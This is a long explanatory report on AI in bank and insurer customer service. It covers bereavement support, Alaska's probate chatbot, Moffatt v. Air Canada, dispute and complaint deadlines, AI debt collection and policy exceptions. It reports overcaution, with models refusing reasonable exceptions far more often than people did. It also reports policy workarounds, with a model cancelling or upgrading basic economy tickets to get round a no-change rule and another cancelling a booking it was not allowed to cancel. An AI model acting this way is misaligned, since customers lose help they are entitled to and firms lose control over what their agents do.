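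The FCA published its review of investment firms in November 2026. According to the FCA's *Bereaved families need support, not a battle with paperwork*, some firms gave thoughtful, personal support, but others kept taking advice fees until they received an original death certificate. ABC Money adds that some wanted the certificate by post, while others accepted an emailed copy once they had checked it. Some firms let only existing customers report a death by phone, which excludes many of the relatives who need to call.

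Staff usually charge deceased clients by accident. *Charging deceased clients accidentally 'more common' than advice profession would like* (Panayi) explains that the front office, which hears about the death, doesn't always tell the back office, which collects the fee. An autopilot connected only to the front office would offer condolences without stopping the fee.

The reviews are better at showing what goes wrong than how often it happens. The investment review drew on 36 case summaries, and the FCA sent its survey to only 12 firms, according to the FCA's *Information on advice firms survey* (2026). The most useful overall figure comes from separate research cited by the FCA (2026), in which 47% of bereaved customers felt they had received the support they needed from financial firms. Complaints are a poor substitute for this kind of survey because, as the FCA says in a passage quoted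 in LBC's *Bereaved families should not have to battle with paperwork, says FCA*, grieving people may not feel able to explain what went wrong.

AI should be compared with the service bereaved customers get now, which is often poor. An adviser with unlimited time and complete records would be better for most of them, but few firms can offer one. AI could probably help most by reducing repeated questions and lost cases, because software can keep one record of everything the family has said. That works only if the firm connects its systems, which would also help its human staff.

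### Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's court system wanted an AI chatbot to guide people through probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property, much as court employees guide callers to its family law helpline. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) took more than fifteen months, though it "was supposed to be a three-month project", according to a consultant who worked on it and was quoted in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

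Inaccurate answers caused much of the delay. The developers had told AVA to use only the court's own material, but when they asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which doesn't exist. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that AVA also inferred wrong legal principles during early tests. Those mistakes are more dangerous, because a user will soon discover that a law school doesn't exist but may act on a plausible, incorrect rule for months.

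The team wrote 91 test questions, but employees had to judge every answer, which took so long that the team cut the list to 16 (15 according to Court Leader's Advantage, 2026). The shorter list mixed common questions with complicated ones and some that AVA had got wrong. A list this short can't establish that a chatbot is reliable. If the questions were a random sample of what people ask, a perfect score on 16 would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 17%, compared with about 3% for a perfect score on all 91. Including past failures makes the test harder, but the developers had corrected AVA's answers to these questions, which makes it easier to pass.

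AVA cost very little to run, at about 11 cents for 20 questions under one set-up. The main expense was the staff time needed to check it, and the court will have to keep checking because the underlying models change. A break-even calculation that counts only the cost per contact would leave out most of the cost of checking.

Early versions also offered too much sympathy. People who tested AVA said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the team removed the condolences.

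Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said the chatbot needed to be 100% accurate because people could be seriously harmed by acting on a wrong answer. She eventually gave up on replicating what the human helpers do. Her caution is understandable, but she held AVA to a standard that no helpline meets. A better test would have asked the court's own staff the same 91 questions and accounted for people who look for help at night, when the realistic alternative may be a search engine.

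The court released AVA in January 2026 with a narrower job. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, AVA explains procedures, suggests forms and links to the pages behind each answer. It can't give legal advice, tell people what to do in their own case, review a form or file anything. In the five steps of a contact, AVA finds and explains the rule, and the user has to decide and act.

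It isn't clear how well AVA has done since then, because the court doesn't appear to have released any accuracy figures. The court keeps transcripts and may have outsiders audit the answers and publish a report. It also tells users to check AVA's answers against the linked pages, which leaves the reviewing to grieving people who came to the chatbot because they found those pages hard to follow.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

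Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada shows what can happen when a customer doesn't check a chatbot's answer. On the day their grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel.

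Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay. It says it offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation in British Columbia's online small claims tribunal. This claim requires proof of five things: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and the customer lost money as a result.

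Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another, or have to check them against each other. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms as well, but never gave him a copy.

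He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages are C$20 too low because of two arithmetic errors. The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, C$10 more than the total in the decision, and one of the reduced fares is C$10 too high. A person can judge a case carefully and humanely and still make arithmetic errors that a simple program would have caught.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The conversation also took place before ChatGPT existed, so it is weak evidence about how often current AI would make this mistake. A modern system with access to the policy page would probably give the right answer. But Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and it should worry any firm that hopes a link or a warning will protect it. AVA's warning is much more prominent than Air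 Canada's link, and a court that offers free information isn't selling anything, so a similar claim against the court might well fail, though a bank would be in a weaker position.

Adding a person would not necessarily have helped. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the death, and an employee said that each flight would cost about C$380 at the reduced rate. No evidence suggests that they discussed when to apply for that rate. The employee who later recognised the mistake could have prevented the lawsuit only if the airline had let staff honour what its chatbot had promised.

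### Whether sympathy from AI counts

AVA's testers got more sympathy than they wanted, while some bank customers got none from the staff they spoke to. Such reactions reflect both how good the words are and who seems to have written them, and researchers have tried to separate the two.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert human responders* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht found that onlookers rated AI's replies to people describing personal experiences as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when the onlookers knew which were which. Yin, Jia and Wakslak studied the recipients of messages in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). Recipients felt more heard by AI's messages than by messages from people, but they felt less heard when they learned that a message came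 from AI.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the label most directly in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote replies to people's accounts of emotional situations, and the researchers labelled the replies as human or AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and was smaller for replies that mostly showed understanding of the situation. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over AI.

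Rubin and colleagues used AI-written replies in both conditions, so their results show how much value a reply loses when it is labelled as AI, not whether it is worse than what a bank adviser would write. A warm message from AI may still be better than an adviser who ignores the customer's distress. The participants also weren't trying to release money from a dead spouse's account, so the effect could be quite different for a bank's customers.

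Participants found a reply less empathic and supportive when they suspected that AI had helped a person write it. A bank that has AI draft its advisers' condolences may therefore lose some of the benefit of employing people, especially if several relatives receive the same paragraph. The copilot can instead show the adviser that the caller sounds upset, or that her husband died on Tuesday, and let the adviser decide what to say. In many places, an autopilot has to disclose that it is AI, so it can't honestly present its condolences as a person's. It should acknowledge the death in one short sentence and then help the customer.

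### Sympathy and fast help

A customer who wants sympathy is better served by a person, alone or with a copilot that handles the searching and note-taking so that the adviser can listen. One who wants a form, a balance or the status of a claim needs speed and accuracy, which favour an autopilot for the routine parts of each task. If she needs an exception or an urgent payment that the AI isn't authorised to approve, speed and accuracy favour a copilot, because a person has to make the decision.

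A widow may want to talk to someone when she first reports the death but, by the sixth document request that same day, want only to upload the certificate. The bank can ask whether she would like to deal with the matter now in the app or speak to someone, and ask again at later stages. It shouldn't try to infer her wishes from her tone.

A sensible default would be to give each family a named adviser who takes the first call and is responsible for the case until the estate is settled. AI could collect documents, answer questions about progress at any hour and remind the adviser when something is overdue. A 20-minute first call costs about £13 at the £40 an hour used in the earlier examples. These calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one £2,000 mistake in every 150 deaths, even without counting any comfort they gave families.

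## Complaints, debts and legal disputes

Some messages change the legal position as soon as the bank receives them. A complaint or a disputed payment, for example, can start a deadline that runs even if neither the adviser nor the AI has recognised the complaint or dispute. An ordinary question carries less risk, because a widow whose question about her electricity bill is misunderstood can ask it again.

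The firm's own words can have legal effect too. If its AI offers £200 to settle a complaint and the customer accepts, the firm may well have to pay, and after *Moffatt v. Air Canada* it is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the chatbot. A message such as "we should have stopped that payment" may later serve as evidence against the firm. An apology is safer because, under the Compensation Act 2006 in England and Wales, it isn't in itself an admission of negligence.

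Customers can also weaken their own legal position. In England and many US states, a borrower who acknowledges an old debt in writing or pays part of it may restart the period in which the creditor can sue. So a small "goodwill payment" that an AI requests in a friendly chat could cost the borrower far more than the amount paid.

Once a lawsuit is likely, the firm has to preserve the relevant records. It should keep the exact words of the chat as well as the AI's summary, because the case may depend on a phrase the summary left out. The firm may also have to stop writing to the customer. Under the US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a debt collector who knows that a lawyer represents a borrower generally has to contact the lawyer instead. If a borrower mentions a lawyer, the AI should ask for the lawyer's name and stop automatic reminders on every channel.

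### One message, two readings

A customer of an American bank opens its app, selects a $600 debit card payment to a furniture shop and types, "I never made this payment and I want it back."

If the AI classifies this as a question about a transaction, it looks up the payment, gives her the shop's name and the date, and asks whether she needs anything else. She gives up, and the bank counts the contact as resolved.

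If the AI reads the message as a dispute, the error rules in Regulation E apply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, publishes these rules with an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, customers can give notice of an error orally or in writing. The notice has to reach the bank within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error, identify the account and explain why the customer thinks something is wrong. Her message meets these conditions even though she never used the word "dispute". The bank then has to follow a timetable:

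| Time limit | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Promptly | Start investigating, without waiting for written confirmation |
| 10 business days after the notice | Decide whether there was an error, or provisionally credit the $600 and continue investigating (in some cases it may hold back up to $50) |
| 2 business days after the provisional credit | Tell her the amount and date, and let her use the money |
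| 45 days after the notice, or 90 for a debit card purchase from a shop | Finish an extended investigation |
| 1 business day after finding an error | Correct it |
| 3 business days after finishing | Report the result; if the bank found no error, explain why in writing and tell her she can ask for the documents it relied on |

Under Regulation E, a request for information about a payment is a notice of error if its purpose is to find out whether there has been an error. So even if she had only asked whether $600 had left her account, her message could have been a notice of error, and the AI could have mistaken it for an ordinary question.

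A bank may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address, but only if it has reasonable procedures for directing them there when they contact the bank another way. A chatbot that repeats the transaction details and ends the chat doesn't direct them there.

The first reading leaves the customer without $600 that she should have had back, at least provisionally, within two weeks. If she tries again 70 days after the statement, her second message is too late to start the timetable, but her first was in time, so the bank has already missed its deadlines. She can prove this if the bank kept her words, but may not be able to if it kept only the label "transaction query". Meanwhile, the thief may have taken more money. Customers who miss the 60-day limit may have to bear later losses that a timely report would have prevented, according to Money Talks News' *Trump’s CFPB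 Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*.

The bank also takes a risk under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which lets a court award three times the customer's losses if the bank neither gave provisional credit in time nor investigated in good faith.

If she had used a credit card, the same message might not have started any deadline. Regulation Z, the federal rules on consumer credit, requires a billing error notice to be in writing. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* explains that an electronic message counts only if the card issuer has told customers it accepts notices that way. The AI should therefore tell her where to send the notice and that it must arrive within 60 days of the statement. If it just replies "I've noted your dispute", she may think she has done enough and lose her rights under the billing error procedure. She would still have her separate protection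 against unauthorised use of the card.

Once a valid notice arrives, the issuer has 30 days to acknowledge it and two complete billing cycles, or at most 90 days, to resolve it. During this time, the issuer may not try to collect the disputed amount or report the customer as late for not paying it. If an AI logs the dispute but isn't connected to the collections system, the issuer could break this rule the next morning. An issuer that doesn't follow the procedure generally has to credit the disputed amount, even if the charge was genuine.

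Since a missed dispute costs so much, AI should log a message as a dispute even when it is unsure. Suppose that handling a question wrongly logged as a dispute costs $10, and that a missed dispute costs the customer and the bank $190 together. Logging is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the message is a dispute exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 190), or 5%. But a poorly described dispute can hurt the customer, because a bank that has fully investigated an error generally has no further duty if the customer raises it again. The AI should record the time of the customer's first message immediately and then ask for facts that would help the investigator.

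### Complaints in the UK

The FCA also defines a complaint broadly, as any spoken or written expression of dissatisfaction with a financial service, justified or not, that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The customer doesn't have to call it a complaint.

The FCA's complaint rules, known as DISP, then set the deadlines. Under *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules*, the firm must promptly acknowledge the complaint in writing and, since June 2026, say when it will respond. It normally has eight weeks to send a final response, in which it accepts the complaint, offers redress without accepting it, or rejects it with reasons. The response must also explain how to take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free service that settles disputes between customers and financial firms. If the firm isn't ready after eight weeks, it must explain the delay and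 tell the customer that they can now go to the ombudsman.

Complaints about payment services have a much shorter time limit of 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. If AI applies the general rules to a payment complaint, the acknowledgement will give a response date about five weeks too late. When a complaint covers both payments and something else, the firm may apply the shorter limit to all of it, which is the safer setting for an automated system.

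Firms can avoid most of this procedure by resolving a complaint within three business days, which is a good reason to let AI fix simple problems quickly. But a complaint is resolved only if the customer accepts the answer, and leaving the chat doesn't count as acceptance.

From 1 January 2027, firms must also count complaints from vulnerable customers in two ways, under the FCA's *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (2025). The first count covers every complaint from someone the firm has identified as vulnerable, even if the complaint is unrelated to the vulnerability. One of the FCA's examples is a customer with a hearing impairment who finds a website hard to navigate. The second count covers complaints that arose because the firm failed to respond to the vulnerability, such as one from a customer with early-stage dementia who received long, complicated explanations.

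When firms report the number of vulnerable complainants to the FCA, they have to include customers whose vulnerability they inferred using software. A firm that is better at detecting vulnerability will therefore report more vulnerable complainants, while a firm whose chatbot doesn't recognise complaints will report fewer complaints and fewer vulnerable complainants. The FCA will use the figures to supervise firms but won't publish them, which reduces the incentive to detect less in order to look better.

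### The CFPB's 2023 paper on chatbots

In 2023, the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* warned that banks' chatbots might not recognise when a customer was raising a dispute or invoking a legal right. All ten of the largest US banks had chatbots by then, and much of the industry used simple programs that followed menus or matched keywords. Such a program might recognise a dispute only if the customer used particular words, and might then repeat the record the customer said was wrong.

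The CFPB made a similar criticism of staff who follow rigid scripts. In one complaint, a bank's chat agent promised to open a dispute and didn't. A second agent confirmed that no dispute had been opened and promised to open one, but it still hadn't appeared 48 hours later. It isn't clear whether these agents were people or software.

The paper is now mainly of historical interest. It relied on complaints, which can show that a failure happens but not how often. Current language models can also usually tell what a customer means without a special phrase, though they may still fail at the next step. In the *CXBench* tests, AI usually reached the right result in banking tasks but almost always missed part of the required procedure.

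The paper remains on the CFPB's website. It never imposed obligations on banks, and it isn't among the 67 guidance documents withdrawn in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). But in that notice the bureau also said it was reducing its enforcement to what the law strictly requires. Money Talks News reports that the bureau closed 1,327 of its 1,552 open supervisory actions in the year to June 2026. *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that it also plans to stop publishing customers' descriptions of their complaints because it considers them one-sided. Without those descriptions, outsiders would find it hard to check whether newer chatbots still miss disputes.

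Regulations E and Z still apply, and states and other federal regulators can still act against banks.

### Why borrowers treated AI and human debt collectors differently

Debt collection depends more on persuasion than most customer service does, because the collector wants the customer to pay. In the Chinese lender's randomised experiment, human collectors who took over from AI on the sixth day recovered most but not all of the money that AI had failed to collect. The lender's rules also created a natural experiment that shows what happens when nobody takes over.

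The lender permanently assigned debts with principal of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to AI, while people took over larger debts by the sixth day. Borrowers just below and just above the limit were otherwise very similar, so a jump in repayments at 300 yuan probably reflects whether AI or a person called them. Choi and colleagues measured the present value of repayments as a share of the amount overdue. The table gives AI's shortfall in percentage points.

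| Time since the due date | AI until day 5, then people, compared with people throughout | AI throughout, compared with debts just above 300 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Day 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
| One year | 0.7 | About 5 |

The early figure in the last column understates the gap because AI also made the first calls on about 80% of the debts just above the limit.

To find out why AI did worse, Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered in the randomised experiment. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on AI within ten seconds, but their conversations with it were about half a minute shorter. Borrowers called by AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and 18 points less likely to pay that day.

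Borrowers also seemed to take promises to AI less seriously. Among those who talked to a person, borrowers who promised to pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who didn't. Among those who talked to AI, the difference was 13 points. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less moral duty towards a machine and less discomfort about breaking their word to one. This is plausible but unproven, because borrowers chose whether to promise and the lender allowed an extra day for promises made to people.

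Some of the human advantage came from phoning borrowers' parents and colleagues, a harsher tactic that staff used more often than AI in the first days until April 2022. After the lender no longer allowed such calls before the fifth day, AI's shortfall by day 4 was 9.4 points, down from 13.3. The AI also improved during the study, so the change in tactics may not explain the whole drop.

The AI followed a script in an obviously synthetic voice, and a modern system could hold a much better conversation. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports the opposite result from two randomised experiments at a loan collection firm, where AI outperformed staff by 49–94% when it displayed an emotion that suited the situation.

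The firm in those experiments didn't tell borrowers that they were talking to AI. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI sold loan renewals as well as skilled staff did, but its success rate fell by 80% when it disclosed at the start that it was AI. How morally bound borrowers feel by a promise may therefore depend on whether they think a person is listening. Where the law requires disclosure, a firm can't count on the results achieved without it.

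The lender's AI also handled disputes badly. When borrowers said they owed nothing, its script had it ask them to recall what they had borrowed. When they said they had already paid, it asked them to check their accounts. A collector should instead log the dispute and send it to someone who can investigate.

### Dividing the work in a dispute

**Recognising and logging** disputes is the part of the work that AI may do better than staff. It can check every message for signs of a dispute, and ordinary program code can count the days. Banks' existing procedures often fail at this. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, in the US Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, reports that examiners have found banks taking more than ten business days without giving provisional credit, or leaving out the interest. The Chinese lender already used AI to find calls that staff had falsely labelled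 as promises to pay, and people checked the results.

AI makes labelling mistakes too. When a research assistant read 100 calls in which the lender's AI had recorded a promise, only 84 contained one. The technology dates from 2021–22, but a false record of a promise or an admission could still hurt a borrower in court. The log should therefore link to the customer's words. None of this evidence compares AI and staff on the same disputes. A bank could make that comparison by having lawyers label a sample of old chats, then testing AI and staff on the sample.

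**Assembling the file and drafting the response** are suitable tasks for a copilot. For some payments, Regulation E's commentary suggests reviewing the account's history and how far the payee is from where the customer lives and usually shops. AI can collect these records in seconds and draft a letter with the required wording. The investigator then has to check whether the reasons follow from the evidence and whether anything is missing.

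**Deciding who is liable** should usually remain with a person, at least when the claim may be rejected. Under both US regulations, a bank may correct the account as the customer asks without investigating, but Regulation Z requires a reasonable investigation before the bank rejects a claim. The bank can't automatically refuse just because the customer didn't file a police report. Grant-only authority fits these rules well. AI could refund small disputed payments immediately, up to a cap per customer, and pass the rest to an investigator.

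Customers' own AI agents make liability harder to decide. A customer may honestly say "I never made this payment" when their shopping agent bought a sofa by mistake. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally Bank have warned customers that they may have to bear such losses. These warnings don't override federal protections, so an investigator has to find out what the customer authorised before relying on the warnings.

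**Negotiating** carries a similar risk, because an offer may bind the firm. According to *EmoDebt* (2025), language models conceded too much compared with human negotiators in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), which used simulated negotiations with altered data. *Everyone is unique* (2026) simulated debtors with varied personalities, and most models succeeded less than 75% of the time.

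A repayment plan is useful only if the borrower can afford it, even if it includes generous concessions. A firm can let AI offer plans within fixed limits, based on the borrower's income and spending, and have a person handle anything outside those limits.

### The case for letting AI decide more

When people make the decisions, customers may wait weeks for an answer. Provisional credit makes the wait easier for Americans who dispute a debit card payment, but DISP has no equivalent for complaints. If AI could reach equally good decisions on the first day, requiring a person to decide would harm most customers.

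People also decide similar cases differently. The UK government plans to make the Chief Ombudsman responsible for all of the Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions so that they are more consistent, according to its *Consultation Response FOS Reform March 2026* (2026). It also wants regular reports on how the ombudsman will treat certain types of complaint. If specialists in settling disputes need such reforms, a bank's own investigators are probably not perfectly consistent either.

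But the reforms aren't about automation, so they don't show that AI would do better. AI can be inconsistent too, as the repeated tests of banking voice agents showed. Online marketplaces have long used software to settle small disputes between buyers and sellers. Their cases are usually simpler than a bank's, because the marketplace isn't judging a claim against itself and often has the delivery record.

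A bank could test the argument by giving AI the files from complaints that the ombudsman has already decided, without the outcomes, and comparing its answers and the staff's original answers with the ombudsman's decisions. If AI agreed with the ombudsman more often than staff did, including on complaints from vulnerable customers, the bank would have a good reason to give it more authority. These cases are harder than average because the customer and the bank couldn't agree, so the bank would also need to test AI on a sample of complaints that never reached the ombudsman.

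### Legal information and legal advice

Customers will ask AI about their rights even if it makes no decisions. Legal information explains the rules, while legal advice applies them to someone's situation and recommends what to do. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, gives the deadlines for credit card disputes in *How long can the bank take to resolve a billing error dispute* and says its answer isn't legal advice.

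For the customer with the $600 payment, "your notice must reach us within 60 days of the statement" is information, and "you should sue the shop instead" is advice. "We sent your statement on 15 April, so report anything else on it that looks wrong by 14 June" is somewhere in between, because it applies a rule to her account. A bank should still tell her this. It knows the dates, and she could lose her rights if she misses the deadline.

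US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice. In England and Wales anyone may give it, although some legal work, such as conducting a lawsuit, is reserved for authorised people. Wherever the customer lives, the bank has a conflict of interest because it may have to pay. Its AI can tell her what the bank decided, why, and how to challenge the decision, but it shouldn't tell her that she has no case.

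A wrong deadline can harm a customer even if it comes with a disclaimer. She may also miss a deadline because the AI refuses to discuss anything legal. If she asks whether she should sue, the AI can say that it can't advise her because the bank is on the other side, then give her the deadlines and suggest a free, independent source of help.

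## Exceptions that no policy foresaw

Regulations set most of the steps in a payment dispute, but some requests aren't covered by any of a firm's written policies. Suppose a widow asks the bank to keep paying her husband's mobile phone bill. His number receives the security codes for the family's email, energy account and funeral plan, so if the phone company cuts it off, she may lose access to all three. The bank's procedure after a death is to cancel subscriptions and keep paying household bills for three months, but it doesn't mention phones.

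### Why policies are always incomplete

A policy can fail a customer in three ways.

| Problem | Example | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is clear but harsh | A family's income is one dollar above the limit for immediate benefits | Whether anyone may waive the rule, and whether to do so |
| Two rules conflict | Staff must follow the instructions of a customer's legal representative, but must also hold payments that look like financial abuse | Which rule takes priority |
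| No rule applies | The husband's phone number | What the firm would have wanted if it had thought of the case |

A manager can often waive a harsh rule, unless it is law. A conflict between two rules will come up again, so the firm should settle it once for everybody. When no rule applies, staff have to work from the purpose of the existing rules.

Policies are incomplete for much the same reason as contracts. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) draws on economists' work on this problem. A complete contract would set out everyone's obligations in every possible situation, but nobody can foresee every situation or afford to write them all down. If deaths differed in only 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a will or whether the spouse lives abroad, there would be more than a million possible combinations.

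Firms also leave rules they know out of their written policies. In the *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) test, a developer writes a support policy from a retailer's records. Some of the documents contradict each other, and the simulated manager knows a few rules that appear in none of them. *PolicyBank* (2026) defines a policy gap as a disagreement between the written policy and the firm's real requirements about at least one action in one situation. Writing more rules closes some of these gaps but can create conflicts, because any two rules could clash in some case, and fifty rules make 1,225 pairs.

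### The case for discretion and against it

In his classic study of discretion, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the daily decisions of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public in effect become the policy people experience. No rulebook covers every person these workers meet, so they have to judge how the rules apply to each one. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) add that organisations have built safeguards around this discretion over decades, including escalation, audits and precedent, and that AI may work without them.

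Lipsky also saw that officials with too many cases may favour the people they find easiest to help or most deserving. AI doesn't necessarily remove this problem. Borkakoty and colleagues built 40 return requests around unclear wording in Amazon's return policy, such as what counts as "unused", and paired each with ten simulated customers. The AI gave extraverted and neurotic customers more favourable outcomes than agreeable ones, although personality had no bearing on which outcomes the policy allowed. If AI treats real customers similarly, a polite widow may do worse than someone who makes a fuss.

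Discretion also attracts fraud. Suppose a bank releases £300 for food before seeing any documents. If one caller in fifty is lying, the bank loses about £6 for each honest family it helps. If word spreads and one caller in five is lying, the loss rises to £75. Callers can reuse a story that fools an AI all night, whereas the next human adviser may not believe it. In its 2025 review of banks, the FCA asked them to balance fraud prevention against customers' need for basic banking.

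### How people and AI decide on exceptions

DiSorbo and colleagues compared how people and AI responded to ten scenarios, each with a rule, a reason to break it, and six levels. In one scenario, a friend has asked you to pay no more than $10 for flour, and the cheapest flour costs from $10.01 to $25, depending on the level. In December 2024, 303 Americans answered all ten scenarios, each at a randomly chosen level.

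The researchers gave the same questions to 13 models:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5
- Meta's Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick

In the customer service scenario, 72.7% of participants would take back a shirt that arrived torn, although the shop accepts returns only in original condition. In the benefits scenario, 79.1% would immediately give food stamps to a family whose monthly income was one dollar over the limit and who might otherwise wait up to 45 days. Participants became stricter as the breach grew. In the pizza delivery example, 59.6% would deliver 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but only about 9% would go 15 miles outside it.

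The models mostly refused, often regardless of the size of the breach. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, Claude in 58, Llama in 55 and Gemini in 48.

Telling the models to use an ethical framework made little difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still wouldn't pay the extra cent for the flour, because the friend might be upset. Step-by-step reasoning also helped little, reducing GPT-4o-mini's average distance from the human refusal rate from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

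Fine-tuning the models on people's answers worked much better. The table gives the average distance from the human refusal rate in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with their explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

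GPT-4o learned much more from 50 answers with explanations than from 303 without them. Gemini did slightly better without explanations, so they aren't always necessary. The GPT-4o comparison is also a little uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for most scenarios, leaving only four or five usable.

The last row shows that the training carried over to situations it hadn't covered. DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the models had just learned to answer yes more often, and found that the models' answers also varied with the size of the breach, much as people's did.

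The questions allowed only yes or no, although a sensible adviser with no power to waive a rule would ask a manager. Under grant-only authority, a strict model would refer the torn-shirt case to a person, and the customer would wait longer but still get the refund. A model that makes exceptions too freely is more dangerous under this arrangement, because nobody reviews its approvals before they take effect.

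#### Whether a survey is the right standard

A regulated firm shouldn't simply aim to agree with the public. British consumers generally have 30 days to reject faulty goods, so in Britain the majority's answer on the torn shirt would also be lawful, and the shop's policy would be at fault. In the food stamps case, the majority's answer may be unlawful, because if the income limit is law, a caseworker may have no power to ignore it, even for one dollar. The respondents didn't have to know the law, pay for the exception or explain it to the next customer who asked for the same thing.

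The measure is a poor target for a firm. If 73% of people would accept the torn shirt, a model matches them perfectly by accepting it 73% of the time, so the shop would turn away more than one in four customers with identical shirts. When DiSorbo and colleagues removed the randomness from their fine-tuned models' answers, the models generally gave the same answer to the same case every time. That consistency is better for customers, even though it can't reproduce the split in people's judgments.

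A bank could use the same training method with better examples, such as its own specialists' decisions and reasons, once a lawyer has checked them. DiSorbo and colleagues expect the method to work for specialists too, and suggest that professionals may follow the policy more closely than the public would.

### Whether newer models are still as strict

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) is the closest test of 2026 models. It examines whether models would help users get around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or deserved an exception. It covers 18 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.

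The models declined 75.4% of these requests. In more than half of the refusals, they had discussed the reason the rule might not deserve compliance. Grok 4 helped most often, at 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive but no better at judging which rules deserve compliance.

A model has more reason to be careful when helping a stranger evade a landlord's rule than when granting an exception to a firm's own rule on the firm's behalf. Even so, the result suggests that a model's ability to explain why a rule shouldn't apply is poor evidence that it will act on that reasoning.

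Models can also be too lenient. Anthropic's safety and capability report on Claude Opus 4.5 describes simulated airline customer service conversations in which the policy ruled out changes to basic economy tickets. The model looked for ways to help customers in difficulty, including one who had to reschedule after a death in the family. Sometimes it cancelled the booking and made a new one, and sometimes it upgraded the ticket to a cabin that allowed changes and then changed the flight. Anthropic found that the model stopped doing this when the policy made clear that it was meant to prevent changes by any route.

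So a firm can't assume that its AI will be too strict. It has to test the model on the firm's own exceptions, and again if it rewords the policy.

### Tests that reward following the policy

Standard tests of service agents help little with this choice. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had one model act as the adviser and another as the customer, then used code to compare the final database with the correct one. To make this comparison possible, they rewrote each task until the policy allowed only one outcome, so the test excludes genuine exceptions by design.

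The best model scored 80.0% on the airline tasks of a later version in November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, notes that some tasks require a refusal, and a model passes them if it changes nothing. A model that refused every request would pass those tasks too. Strictness still has value. In one run, GPT-4o-mini cancelled a booking that the policy didn't allow it to cancel and promised the customer a $208 refund.

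Low scores can also reflect faults in the test. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including contradictory policies. Claude Opus 4.5 lost marks for its workarounds. It scored 70.1% on the later airline tasks as published and 87.8% after Anthropic fixed loopholes and other errors in them.

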